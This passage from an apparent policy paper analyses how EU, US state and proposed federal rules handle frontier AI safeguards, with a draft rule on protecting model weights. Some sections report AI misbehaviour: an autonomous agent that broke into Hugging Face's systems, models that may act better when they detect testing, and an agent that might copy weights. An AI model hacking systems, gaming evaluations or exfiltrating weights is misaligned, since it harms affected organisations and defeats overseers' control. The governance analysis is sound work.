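Appendix 4 lists 25 objectives and attaches at least one measure to each. Some measures are exact. Developers must encrypt stored weights with at least 256-bit security and keep the keys on a Trusted Platform Module, a chip that protects cryptographic keys. They must also check at least every six months who is authorised to access unreleased weights. Others are looser, such as frequent mock attacks "as appropriate".

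Measure 6.2 lets a developer replace a listed measure with an alternative that achieves the same objective. The Code gives the developer's organisation and digital infrastructure only as examples of reasons for doing so, so a developer may choose an alternative even if it could take the listed measure.

This freedom is sometimes useful. Suppose a developer keeps its encryption keys in one tamper-resistant vault instead of on a chip in every server. The vault may be better than the chips at meeting the objective of preventing unauthorised access to the weights in storage and in transit. A rule that allowed no substitutes would still require the chips.

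A substitute has to achieve only the objective, not match the protection of the listed measure. Eight of the 25 objectives call for a "reduction of the risk" without specifying how large it must be. For social engineering, in which attackers trick employees, the listed measure is email filtering. Suppose a developer receives 1,000 phishing emails a year, its employees fall for 4 percent of those that reach them, and a filter would stop 950. Two attacks would succeed with the filter and 40 without it. If the developer instead runs a training course that lowers the rate to 3 percent, 30 attacks would succeed. The course reduces the risk, but 15 times as many attacks succeed as with the filter. It would not be accepted under the payment card standard, which requires a substitute to provide a similar level of defence.

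Seven other objectives call for "prevention". This sounds absolute, but no measure prevents every intrusion, so somebody must again decide how much is enough.

The developer's defences as a whole must still meet the Security Goal, and the Act still requires adequate security. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, could also cite a recital in the Code that welcomes alternatives with "equal or superior safety or security outcomes". But a recital only helps to interpret the Code, and Measure 6.2 itself does not mention equality. An official who objected to the training course might therefore have to show that the developer's defences as a whole were too weak, which is much harder than showing that a course is worse than a filter.

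A developer can use a substitute without prior approval, but Measure 7.3 requires it to justify the substitute in a Model Report, which the AI Office normally receives by the time the model goes on the market. The AI Office can let a developer acting in good faith submit the report up to 15 business days late, and the interim report due in the meantime does not have to cover substitutes. The weights exist before the launch, often for months, and a thief could copy them at any point. The AI Office may see the developer's safety framework earlier, but the framework only has to describe its measures at a high level. If a developer uses a model only internally, there is no launch to trigger the report.

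The reporting duty is still a clear improvement on New York's MFA clause, because the regulator receives a justification for every substitute without having to ask. The AI Office could use these reports to compile the kind of register New York lacks. Substitutes do not expire, but developers must generally update the reports on their most capable models every six months, which gives the AI Office regular chances to question the substitutes.

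### Safety measures as examples

The Code treats safety differently from security. Measure 5.1 requires "appropriate" mitigations that are robust enough against attempts to get around them. Its examples include removing harmful material from training data, filtering users' requests and the model's answers, training the model to refuse some requests, and giving vetted users access first. The measure does not need a substitution clause because a developer may use none of these examples if its other mitigations are appropriate.

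The developer also decides what the mitigations must achieve. Under Measure 4.1, it defines measurable risk tiers based on what the model can do and explains how it will use them to judge whether the risk is acceptable. It must include a safety margin to account for, among other things, abilities its tests may have missed. Measure 4.2 then bars it from proceeding with a model whose risks it has not found acceptable.

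Suppose a developer's tier for biological weapons begins when a model gives novices substantial help with a laboratory procedure. The developer chooses the procedure, the test and the score that counts as substantial. Because the regulated company writes the criterion, this is closer to a management-based rule than to the performance standard it resembles. The AI Office can challenge a badly chosen tier but has no official figure to compare it with.

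### Two exits from outside evaluation

The Code also requires developers to have qualified independent evaluators test their models, with two exceptions given in Appendix 3.5. This is a specific mandate because an official can check whether the tests took place.

The first applies to a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The new model must not raise any materially different risk scenario, and its scores on relevant benchmarks must be no higher than the reference model's, apart from negligible or harmless differences. The developer must also know of no other difference that would materially increase the risk. This is sensible for a smaller version of a model that outsiders have already tested. But a model released before the Code's publication can be a reference model without having gone through the Code's assessment, if the developer has good information about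 it and no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. If the reference model later loses that status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the assessment it skipped.

A developer may also go without outside evaluation if it cannot find qualified evaluators. It must have started looking early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days. It must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable, and explain in its Model Report why the exception applied. Unlike a compensating control, this exception does not require a substitute for the missing evaluation. The temporary variance for US employers that lack specialists is similar, but it expires, whereas a developer can use the Code's exception for each new model.

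### Signatories and enforcement

Most leading Western developers, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, signed the Code in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, so it has to show "alternative adequate means" of compliance for any model with systemic risk that it offers in the EU.

The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission's powers to enforce them by demanding information, access to models or recalls began a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Providers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

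The Commission has had enforcement powers for only four months, so it has had little time to test how strictly Measure 6.2 limits substitutes. Outsiders also have few ways to find out, because developers send their full Model Reports to the AI Office and must publish summaries only if these are needed to reduce risk.

### State laws that enforce a developer's own plan

California's legislature first tried to combine a general duty with a specific mandate in SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to avoid causing catastrophic harm, and to be able to shut their models down promptly. Meeting one requirement would not have excused a developer from the other. For example, being able to shut a model down would not have excused a developer for carelessly releasing one that helped someone build a weapon. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill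 in September 2024, objecting that it singled out the largest models without considering how people used them. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2025) attributes the later shift in state bills from liability towards transparency partly to this controversy.

SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, requires a large frontier developer to write, publish and follow a safety framework that explains how it assesses and mitigates catastrophic risks and protects unreleased model weights. This is a management-based rule, because the statute lists the topics and lets the developer decide how to address them. Some of the procedural duties are specific mandates, such as reporting a critical safety incident within 15 days. The law does not include a duty of reasonable care or require an off switch.

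The Carnegie report *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) defends this approach as a way to learn about risks that change too quickly for fixed rules. California trusts the companies to design their own practices and requires them to disclose evidence that the government can verify. The report lists several choices that California still has to make, including how detailed the frameworks should be. The level of detail matters because a promise to use "appropriate safeguards" doesn't name a particular measure that anyone could check for.

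SB 53 has no compensating-control clause, but a developer can replace a safeguard by editing its framework. For example, a developer whose framework requires two employees to approve every copy of the weights could switch to an automatic alert, as long as it publishes the revised framework and a justification within 30 days. The alert does not have to protect the weights equally well, and no official has to agree to the change. The main check on such changes is that journalists, rivals and the state can compare the two versions.

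California's law may also encourage developers to promise few specific safeguards, because they can break the law by missing any one they promise. US pipeline operators also write their own security plans, but their regulator sets the outcomes and must approve each plan, whereas California does neither.

New York's RAISE Act originally went further and would have banned developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments agreed with Governor Kathy Hochul removed this general duty and brought the law close to California's. The amended law takes effect in January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. The law's new oversight office will be part of the Department of Financial Services, which also enforces the MFA rule and has years of experience with companies that certified compliance too readily. Illinois has adopted a similar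 framework, according to *Trust but Verify*.

IAPP's *A View from DC* puts the maximum penalties in the state laws at $1 million to $3 million, which is small for a company that spends billions on training. Developers can still face ordinary negligence claims, and a plaintiff could use a developer's failure to follow its own framework as evidence.

### The FRONTIER Act

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft federal law that would have overridden state rules on AI development for three years. According to IAPP, it would have raised the maximum fine to $1 million per violation per day. They later split the draft into separate bills, and its rules on catastrophic risk became the FRONTIER Act.

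As introduced in July, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) resembles SB 53 but adds more outside checks. Large developers would publish and follow a framework, and an independent auditor would check every year whether they had. A new official in the Commerce Department would set the minimum that frameworks must cover. For the largest companies, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, a licensed verification organisation would also judge whether their frameworks and practices achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation".

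The bill defines mitigation as acceptable when a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This general duty is weak in one respect, because the developer of a very useful model could omit cheap precautions unless the Commerce Department's rules or the verifier required them. Suppose a model would bring benefits worth $50 billion and has a 1 percent chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected loss of $10 billion. A $100 million safeguard that halved the chance would save $5 billion in expected harm, so leaving it out would be plainly unreasonable under the Sedona Conference's test. Yet the model would pass the bill's test without it.

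The bill is stronger on the independence of the people who judge the safeguards. A verifier must show that it is independent of the AI industry, and it can lose its licence if models it verified fall short. It can keep the licence if it identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction that the developer failed to make. Verifiers would therefore have a reason to report weaknesses, which assessors who depend on clients for repeat business often lack.

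Trahan has since revised the bill without Obernolte, who is not formally a sponsor of the new version. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the outline she published on 19 November would keep more protective state laws and override weaker ones. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, call the revised version the least prescriptive of the three main federal proposals, because it sets no binding safety standards. Since it lists no required safeguards, developers would have none to replace with compensating controls.

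### Bills that would let the government say no

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026. It would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and would rely on independent verification organisations for the testing. The approval requirement is a specific mandate, since a model either has approval or does not. Whether developers could substitute one safeguard for another would depend on the approval criteria. If these describe results, developers could use any safeguards that achieve them. If they name measures, substitution would require a provision like the equivalent-safety clause for aircraft designs. In both cases, someone outside the company would decide whether it could release the model. Under the EU's Code and SB 53, the developer decides, although the Code usually requires outside evaluators to test the model and its safeguards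 first.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by two Democrats and one Republican in the House, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. According to Hashim and colleagues, the evaluators would test models before the company released them or used them internally, so the draft would cover the internal models that the EU's Model Reports can miss. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block those that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. The draft comes closest to combining government standards with a general duty, because a developer whose model met every standard could apparently still have to pay for harm the model caused.

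The draft would also let the government limit how fast a company's models improve or what goes into developing them. A limit on capabilities would be a performance standard, and the regulator would need a test that companies could not easily game. A limit on inputs such as computing power would be easier to inspect, but a company that found a more efficient training method could comply and still make rapid progress. Most of the measures would take 18 months to come into force, which Hashim considers the draft's biggest problem.

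The most specific proposal is the AI Kill Switch Act, which revives the shutdown requirement from SB 1047. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it in July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) would require large AI companies to be able to stop their systems, and could order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident. Defying an emergency order could cost a company $20 million a day. DHS would have to set rules for how quickly a system must stop and how companies should prove that the switch works. Without a deadline, a company that needed a week to shut down its model might claim to comply.

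The bill also shows how a narrowly worded mandate can miss the event that prompted it. According to Broadband Breakfast, the bill covers systems that a company offers to others and incidents that occur outside structured testing. The Hugging Face breach began during an internal evaluation and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. A general duty to prevent such harm would not depend on where the incident started.

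### The White House Accord

Companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump in September 2026. Reuters reported in December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

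These commitments resemble specific mandates in form, because anyone can check whether a company has hired an auditor, but no statute makes them binding. They concern how a company organises its safety work and do not require particular safeguards. The auditors will start at least a month before the minimum standards exist, so at first they will have to use the companies' own policies or choose their own criteria. The wording of the standards will determine whether companies can use substitutes. A standard that required "effective access controls" would let companies choose the method, while one that required two people to approve any copying of weights would need an exception to let companies use a better method.

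| Rule or proposal | Status in December 2026 | Main type | Can a developer use a substitute? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code, security | In use by signatories | Specific mandates under a general duty | Yes, if it achieves the objective; no prior approval |
| EU Code, safety | In use by signatories | Management-based rule under a general duty | Free choice, because the listed measures are examples |
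| California, New York and Illinois laws | Enacted; New York's starts in January 2027 | Management-based rule | In California, by amending its framework and publishing the reasons |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill under revision | Management-based rule with outside assessment | No listed safeguards to replace |
| MONITOR Act | Bill | Licence before release | Depends on the criteria for approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government standards plus liability | Depends on the standards |
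| AI Kill Switch Act | Bill | Specific mandate | Depends on DHS's rules |
| White House Accord | Voluntary | Outside audit and internal controls | Depends on standards due in January |

Any bill the present Congress has not passed when it ends in early January 2027 will lapse. Lieu wants the AI Kill Switch Act passed before then. The sponsors of the other proposals will probably have to reintroduce them in the new Congress. Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats in that Congress, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). None of the three main proposals would override stronger state laws, so a state could add a list of required safeguards even if Congress did not.

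## Whether the combination suits mandated safety measures for advanced AI

Congress will probably consider new versions of these bills in 2027, and their sponsors will have to decide which safety measures to name. For some dangers but not others, developers of advanced AI have measures that an inspector can check.

### What an inspector can check today

In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) considered how specific rules could sensibly be for nine safety practices, based on how well experts understand the risk, whether it is clear which behaviour would reduce it, and how far developers' interests match the public's. They thought rules on reporting could be quite specific, because governments know roughly what information they want. Rules on security for model weights could be moderately specific, because security depends heavily on technical details but experts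 had already written fairly prescriptive guidance. They thought rules on testing models, preventing misuse and screening training data should stay general for now.

Outside testing now looks easier to mandate than they suggested, if the rule specifies the testers' access and lets them choose the tests. An inspector can check whether independent testers had access to a model, for how long, and whether the developer let them switch off its safeguards. It is much harder to check whether the tests would have revealed a dangerous ability, because results depend on *elicitation*, which means drawing out abilities that a model does not show when simply asked. Testers may have to give the model tools or train it further, and the best method differs from model to model.

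Whether a model has safe aims is the hardest thing to check. Researchers call a model misaligned if it pursues goals its developers did not intend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that catastrophe from misalignment is unlikely, partly on the grounds that the company's models probably lack strong hidden abilities and that undetected severe misalignment is very unlikely. An inspector can confirm that Anthropic wrote the argument and that outsiders reviewed it, but no instrument shows whether the claims are true.

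| Measure | What an inspector can check | What remains a judgement | Suitable rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting model weights | Encryption, access lists, approval of copies | Whether the defences would stop a foreign state | Specific mandates plus a general duty |
| Incident reporting | Whether a report arrived on time | Which near-misses matter | Specific mandate |
| Outside testing | Testers' independence, access and time | Whether the tests would find the danger | Specific mandate for access, general duty for content |
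| Preventing misuse | Whether filters run, and how many test attacks succeed | Which attacks will come next | Performance standard plus a general duty |
| Safe aims | Whether the developer made an argument and outsiders reviewed it | Whether the argument is right | Management-based rule plus a general duty |

A compensating-control clause is useful only where the law requires a specific measure, because a substitute has to be judged against that measure. Such a clause could apply to controls on copies of a model's weights, since a developer can compare one method of control with another. Nobody can yet name a measure that makes a model's aims safe, so there would be no standard for judging a substitute.

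### Principles first, or a minimum that rises

Schuett and colleagues recommend starting with high-level principles, such as a duty to reduce risk to an acceptable level, and adding rules as good practice emerges. Developers employ many of the leading safety researchers and know their own models best. If the law prescribes a measure, developers have less reason to invent a better one. A regulator can also judge a company's safeguards more easily than it can design them. The few companies at the frontier are also rich enough to cope with a vague rule, unlike a small gas-pipeline operator.

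The recommendation also calls for close supervision and an urgent effort to build up the regulator's expertise. Regulators might work permanently in developers' offices. California's SB 53 adopted the flexible part without most of the supervision, so it is a poor test of the principles-first approach.

Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that more rules might be better if their assumptions are wrong. They are also unsure whether developers' incentives are a reason for detailed rules or for flexible duties, since companies that put profit before safety may abuse a flexible duty but may also meet only the letter of a detailed rule. American nuclear regulation developed in the opposite order, starting with concrete rules and becoming more flexible later.

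*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, gives more weight to rules. It compares seven American security regimes, including those for nuclear plants, chemical facilities, health data and payment cards. It also draws on interviews with 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity, though few worked at AI companies at the time.

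The clearest finding is that firms often haven't taken the measures they say they have. The Pentagon used to let contractors certify their own cybersecurity. Audits in 2019 found that some lacked multi-factor authentication and handled known vulnerabilities badly, and many contractors must now use outside assessors. Health regulators found widespread violations when they began auditing firms without waiting for a complaint. But audits need staff, and the number of HIPAA investigators fell by 30 percent between 2010 and 2023, reaching 60 at one point, although the rules cover more than a million organisations. An AI regulator could examine each frontier developer closely because there are only a handful of them.

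Mitch and colleagues sketch a hybrid regime for protecting AI models from theft and misuse. Every covered developer would have to adopt a basic set of prescribed controls. Developers whose models took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train would also have to achieve outcomes, such as preventing sophisticated state attackers from stealing or altering the weights. They would submit a security plan for approval, and government testers would try to break in. These attempts would test whether a developer had achieved the outcome, whereas the four pipeline outcomes have no such test. However, the prescribed controls would come from federal technical standards that did not yet exist, and the number of training calculations is only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is.

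Mitch and colleagues rate this regime highest for security and expect it to burden industry the most. They based the rating on their reasoning about legal powers and incentives. They could not tell which approach works best because there was too little public data on how secure firms are under each of the seven regimes.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, wants the federal government to set a minimum standard for AI developers' safety frameworks and keep raising it. Under the plan in ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, each covered developer would publish a framework that addresses five kinds of risk, including cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control over a model. Government examiners would check whether the developer follows its framework (compliance) and whether the framework meets the federal minimum (adequacy). Private verifiers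 could eventually help check compliance, but the government would always judge adequacy itself. Passing an examination would not protect a developer from lawsuits.

The regulator would revise the minimum in regular cycles and could never accept a smaller margin of safety than before. This rule would stop developers from weakening their promises when competition gets tougher. The regulator could still drop a technique that better science had made unnecessary. But it can tell whether dropping a technique would reduce safety only if it can measure the margin, which nobody can yet do for misalignment. The plan could also make developers reluctant to demonstrate an expensive safeguard, because the regulator might then require it of everyone.

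ARI responds to the complaint that binding standards are premature by saying that the Trump administration already regularly prevents the release of frontier models, using criteria it has not specified. Developers in that position bear the burden of regulation without knowing what they have to do. With a published minimum, even a crude one, they would at least know what was required.

### Supervising companies, certifying them or suing them

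Some people prefer alternatives to prescribing measures. One is entity-based oversight, in which a regulator supervises the whole company instead of setting requirements for each model. A company uses the same staff, computers and managers for every model it trains, including those it never releases. A supervisor who knows the company can notice that its security team has lost half its people, which no list of measures for a particular model would reveal. ARI borrows from this approach by proposing a standing team like the one the Federal Reserve uses to supervise the largest banks.

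David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports before resigning in protest, has made a related argument about culture, that "we need to look deeper than specific rules or new laws". The commentator thezvi, who quotes him in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, adds that people determined to game a rule will always manage to, but still wants rules and laws as well as a better culture. Robinson's warning about the limits of mandates is fair, but a law can't order a company to have a good culture. A supervisor who found a careless culture would still need the power to demand something definite, such as a second approval before anyone copies a model's weights.

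Private certification is another alternative. In one option that Mitch and colleagues describe, an industry consortium would write security standards and certify the developers that met them. Engineers who run these systems would probably write more practical rules than officials would, and companies might take their own rules more seriously. But developers could refuse to join, so the consortium would be tempted to keep its standards low. The payment card industry avoids this problem because a shop that breaks the rules risks losing the ability to take cards, but no consortium of AI developers controls anything its members need as badly.

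Certificates can also be wrong. Researchers tested the scanning tools used to check payment card security and found that some missed known vulnerabilities, so businesses with serious weaknesses received certificates. ARI would let private verifiers work only under government supervision. Developers' fees would pass through a fund run by the regulator, and no verifier could earn more than a set share of its revenue from one developer. ARI thinks there is no healthy market for such verifiers yet.

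Supporters of liability would leave the choice of safeguards to the developer and make it pay for the harm its models cause. A developer that expected to pay would look for the cheapest precautions that work, and no official would have to guess what these are. This works only if the developer or a court can estimate how much a precaution reduces the risk.

### What "reasonable" means for a $100 billion harm

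Suppose that a catastrophe involving an AI model would do $100 billion of harm. Some experts think a proposed safeguard would lower the yearly chance of it by one in a million, and others think by one in a thousand. Under the Sedona Conference's test, the developer should adopt the safeguard if it costs less than the harm it is expected to prevent.

| Reduction in yearly chance | Expected harm prevented each year |
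|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $100,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | $1 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | $10 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | $100 million |

If the safeguard costs $5 million a year, leaving it out is reasonable under the first two estimates but not the last two. Britain's stricter "grossly out of proportion" test does not help much. If "grossly" meant ten times, the developer would have to spend up to $1 million under the lowest estimate and up to $1 billion under the highest, which is still a thousandfold difference.

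Experience will not settle the question soon. To be 95 percent confident that a developer's yearly chance of causing a catastrophe is below one in a thousand, we would need almost 3,000 years of operation without one, because 0.999 to the power of 2,995 is about 0.05. Ten developers operating at the same time would take about 300 years to accumulate that record, and by then their models would be very different from today's.

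The general duty still settles the easy cases. On every estimate in the table, a precaution that costs $50,000 a year is worth taking and one that costs $200 million is not. A developer that left the keys to its weights in a shared folder would have no defence. The duty also covers events that a list omits, such as the Hugging Face breach, which fell outside the narrow wording of the AI Kill Switch Act. But most of the serious disputes will concern safeguards that cost between $100,000 and $100 million, and for those the word "reasonable" gives a developer, regulator or judge little guidance.

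A lawsuit after a catastrophe may also come too late to help much. The largest developers are worth more than $100 billion, but they could lose much of that value after the disaster that made them liable. A smaller developer could not pay the damages. If someone used a model to help design a weapon, the victims might be unable to prove which model was used or that its help made a difference. Liability is more useful for smaller and more frequent harms, where courts can determine what went wrong and award damages that a company can pay.

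### How far outsiders can judge a developer's safety case

A regulator could ask independent experts whether a developer's safeguards are adequate, rather than wait for a disaster. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has tried to assess this several times with Anthropic, and its reviews show how difficult it is.

Anthropic's August 2026 report raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that estimate for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted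 the review but did neither.

Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, but they attributed this mainly to the models not being capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less to the company's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The internal version also contained examples, missing from the public one, that made Anthropic's monitoring look weaker.

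Why the risk was low matters more to a regulator than the finding that it was low. If good safeguards had kept it low, the regulator could require Anthropic to maintain them and other developers to copy them. The regulator can't rely on limited capability in the same way, because Anthropic's next model will probably be more capable. Someone who read only the public report would also have overestimated how good the monitoring was.

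METR had much better access for its next review, which concerned the danger of AI speeding up AI research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the investigation lasted 11 weeks. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that the models of 15 July posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. According to METR's earlier *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the previous report, from February, did not adequately support its conclusion that this risk was very low.

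Better access did not remove the uncertainty. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to read it. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions, but outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning behind them.

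A law could give the regulator access to everything, but that would not make the evidence clearer. Experts who had spent weeks on the question could offer only a best guess about whether safety measures were adequate, and a court would find it hard to fine a company based on a guess. The judges in the LabMD case objected to a data security order for a similar reason, although data security was far better understood than AI safety. An examiner could more easily establish whether Anthropic had followed its own plan. ARI is therefore right to separate compliance from adequacy, but its proposal relies on the government being able to judge both.

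### How Anthropic has changed its own safeguards

Developers already replace their safeguards without a legal equivalence test, because they write their own safety frameworks. Anthropic publishes a lot about its safeguards, so its changes are fairly easy to follow.

The largest change came in early 2026, when Anthropic adopted version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, says that the new version abandoned the company's commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally if it could not give enough assurance about the risks. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, a post on the blog thezvi, reproduces the reply from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and summarises him as defending the change on the grounds that the company needed flexibility.

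According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, version 3 added risk reports every three to six months, a published plan for future safety work, and a requirement that the company's security protect against insiders. But he reads the policy as a statement of plans, because Anthropic can change it at any time. The reports are useful, since METR would otherwise have had much less to review. However, they would fail any serious equivalence test as a substitute for a promise to stop, because even when a report shows that a model is dangerous, someone still has to decide not to train or use it.

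A developer can also keep a safeguard but change the threshold that triggers it. Anthropic's August report lists updated thresholds for the automation of AI research and the development of novel biological and chemical weapons. Such updates may be sensible, because researchers learn more about how to recognize a dangerous ability. A rule that controlled only the replacement of safeguards would not cover these threshold changes.

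Calvin also criticises Anthropic for writing a separate "frontier compliance framework", which he says is weaker than the main policy and has no binding provisions on models the company uses internally. Amodei again cites flexibility, according to thezvi. If a state can enforce only the weaker document, a company has good reason to keep its more ambitious promises in the other one. California's law may therefore encourage companies to promise little in the documents that the state can enforce.

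Sometimes a developer fails to apply a safeguard. Anthropic uses filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web reports that these filters did not run on 133 million conversations with contractors between May 2025 and April 2026. Anthropic disclosed the gap itself in the August report. The case supports specific mandates, because a filter either ran on a conversation or did not, and an inspector with access to the logs could have found the gap without deciding what level of risk was acceptable.

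Commercial pressure also affects safeguards that work. Amodei says Anthropic's biological filters block so many harmless requests that biologists joke about them, and that competitors advertise their models as more permissive. Anthropic has kept the filters strict, but a developer with weaker finances might persuade itself that a looser filter was equivalent, as a security chief in New York might approve a cheap alternative to multi-factor authentication.

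Flexibility can also make a company safer. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that, after incidents of its own, Anthropic temporarily stopped many safety tests that gave its models internet access and added live monitoring to web-search tests that still needed a connection. A law that required those tests in a fixed form would have forced Anthropic to break the law or continue a dangerous practice. Nuclear plants have an exception for emergencies like this, and a testing mandate for AI would need one too.

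### Whether anyone can show that two safeguards are equal

Equivalence is easiest to show for safeguards that developers can attack thousands of times. Suppose a developer wants to replace a filter that misses 1 in 1,000 dangerous requests with a cheaper one, and the regulator worries that the new filter misses 2 in 1,000. Testers would need roughly 23,500 attempts on each filter to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. This comparison is feasible because software can generate that many requests quickly, whereas a company could not test its locked server room that often.

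The result would apply only to requests like those in the test. According to Ryan, Anthropic warns that safety tests can be easy to manipulate and hard to reproduce, and that small choices, such as the order of the answer options, can change the scores. The company also points out that people often obtain harmful information by asking for a little more each time. Two filters might therefore score the same on single questions but perform very differently by the fifth message of a conversation. The regulator should choose the test and keep part of it secret, or developers will tune their filters to pass it.

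The comparison also goes out of date when the developer changes the model. METR's account, as reported by The Indian Express, describes three unreleased Anthropic models that finished training between July and October 2026. An investigation as long as METR's could begin with one model and end after the company had trained its successor. A substitute that depends on the model's behaviour, such as training it to refuse certain requests, would need new tests for each model. More capable models may also recognise that they are being tested and behave better than usual, so the new results could make the substitute look more effective than it is.

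Weight protection depends much less on the model. A rule that two people must approve every copy works the same way for an old model and a new one. The threat changes, because a more valuable model attracts better attackers, and an AI agent inside the company's network might try to copy the weights itself. But an engineer can still work out which people and machines could get past a control, and testers can try to do so from each position. A bounded substitution clause is therefore more promising for weight protection than for safeguards that depend on how a model behaves.

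### A draft rule for model weights

The following draft combines a few specific mandates with a general duty and allows one substitution.

1. A covered developer must encrypt stored model weights, log all access to them, and have two authorised employees approve every copy that leaves its secure system. These duties begin when training produces the first saved weights, even if the developer never releases the model.
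2. Taking these measures does not excuse the developer from keeping security that is adequate against the attackers the regulator names each year.
3. The developer may not replace encryption or logging. It may replace two-person approval if the regulator agrees in advance.
4. The developer must show that the substitute stops each attack on the regulator's list at least as often as two-person approval would. An independent tester who did not help design the substitute must try both, including from the account of an authorised employee.
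5. The regulator's approval ends after six months. It ends sooner if an attack gets past the substitute or the developer trains a model in a higher risk category.
6. In an emergency the developer may use a substitute immediately, but must tell the regulator within 24 hours and apply for approval or restore two-person approval within 14 days.
7. The regulator keeps a confidential register of substitutes and publishes yearly totals.

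Unlike the EU's code, this draft requires developers to get approval before using a substitute, and requires the substitute to be compared directly with the measure it replaces. It also covers models that a developer uses only internally. The time limit, the outside tester and the register address failures that occurred with nuclear fire watches and on the power grid.

Suppose a developer wants to replace two-person approval with an automatic alert to its security team whenever someone copies the weights. The tester logs in as an authorised employee, starts a copy at three in the morning and finishes before anyone reads the alert. Two-person approval would have stopped this, so the regulator rejects the replacement.

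Another developer proposes a device that lets only 10 gigabytes a day leave the secure system. The model's weights take up 2,000 gigabytes, so a thief would need 200 days to remove a complete copy, and the security team reviews the logs every week. The device would also slow down two employees working together, whom two-person approval would not stop. If the tester cannot raise the limit from one employee's account or hide the transfers from the log, the regulator could reasonably approve the device.

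The hardest objection to answer is that the test leaves out the attackers who matter most. A foreign intelligence service may use methods that nobody has listed. The regulator would then compare the two controls only against ordinary thieves and dishonest employees, and its approval might persuade the company that its weights were safe from a state. The regulator could reduce this problem by drawing on the intelligence agencies' knowledge, as Schuett and colleagues suggest, and by sending in government testers, as Mitch and colleagues propose, but the test would still miss some methods.

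When the evidence is unclear, the draft keeps the mandated measure in place. A developer that believes its 10-gigabyte limit works can add it at any time without permission, as long as two people still approve each copy. In most cases this is less convenient for the developer but does not harm the public. The rule does harm only if two-person approval is itself a weakness, perhaps because it gives more employees access to the system that controls copying. The developer would then have to prove this to a regulator that may know less about the system, and the weights would be less secure until the developer succeeded.
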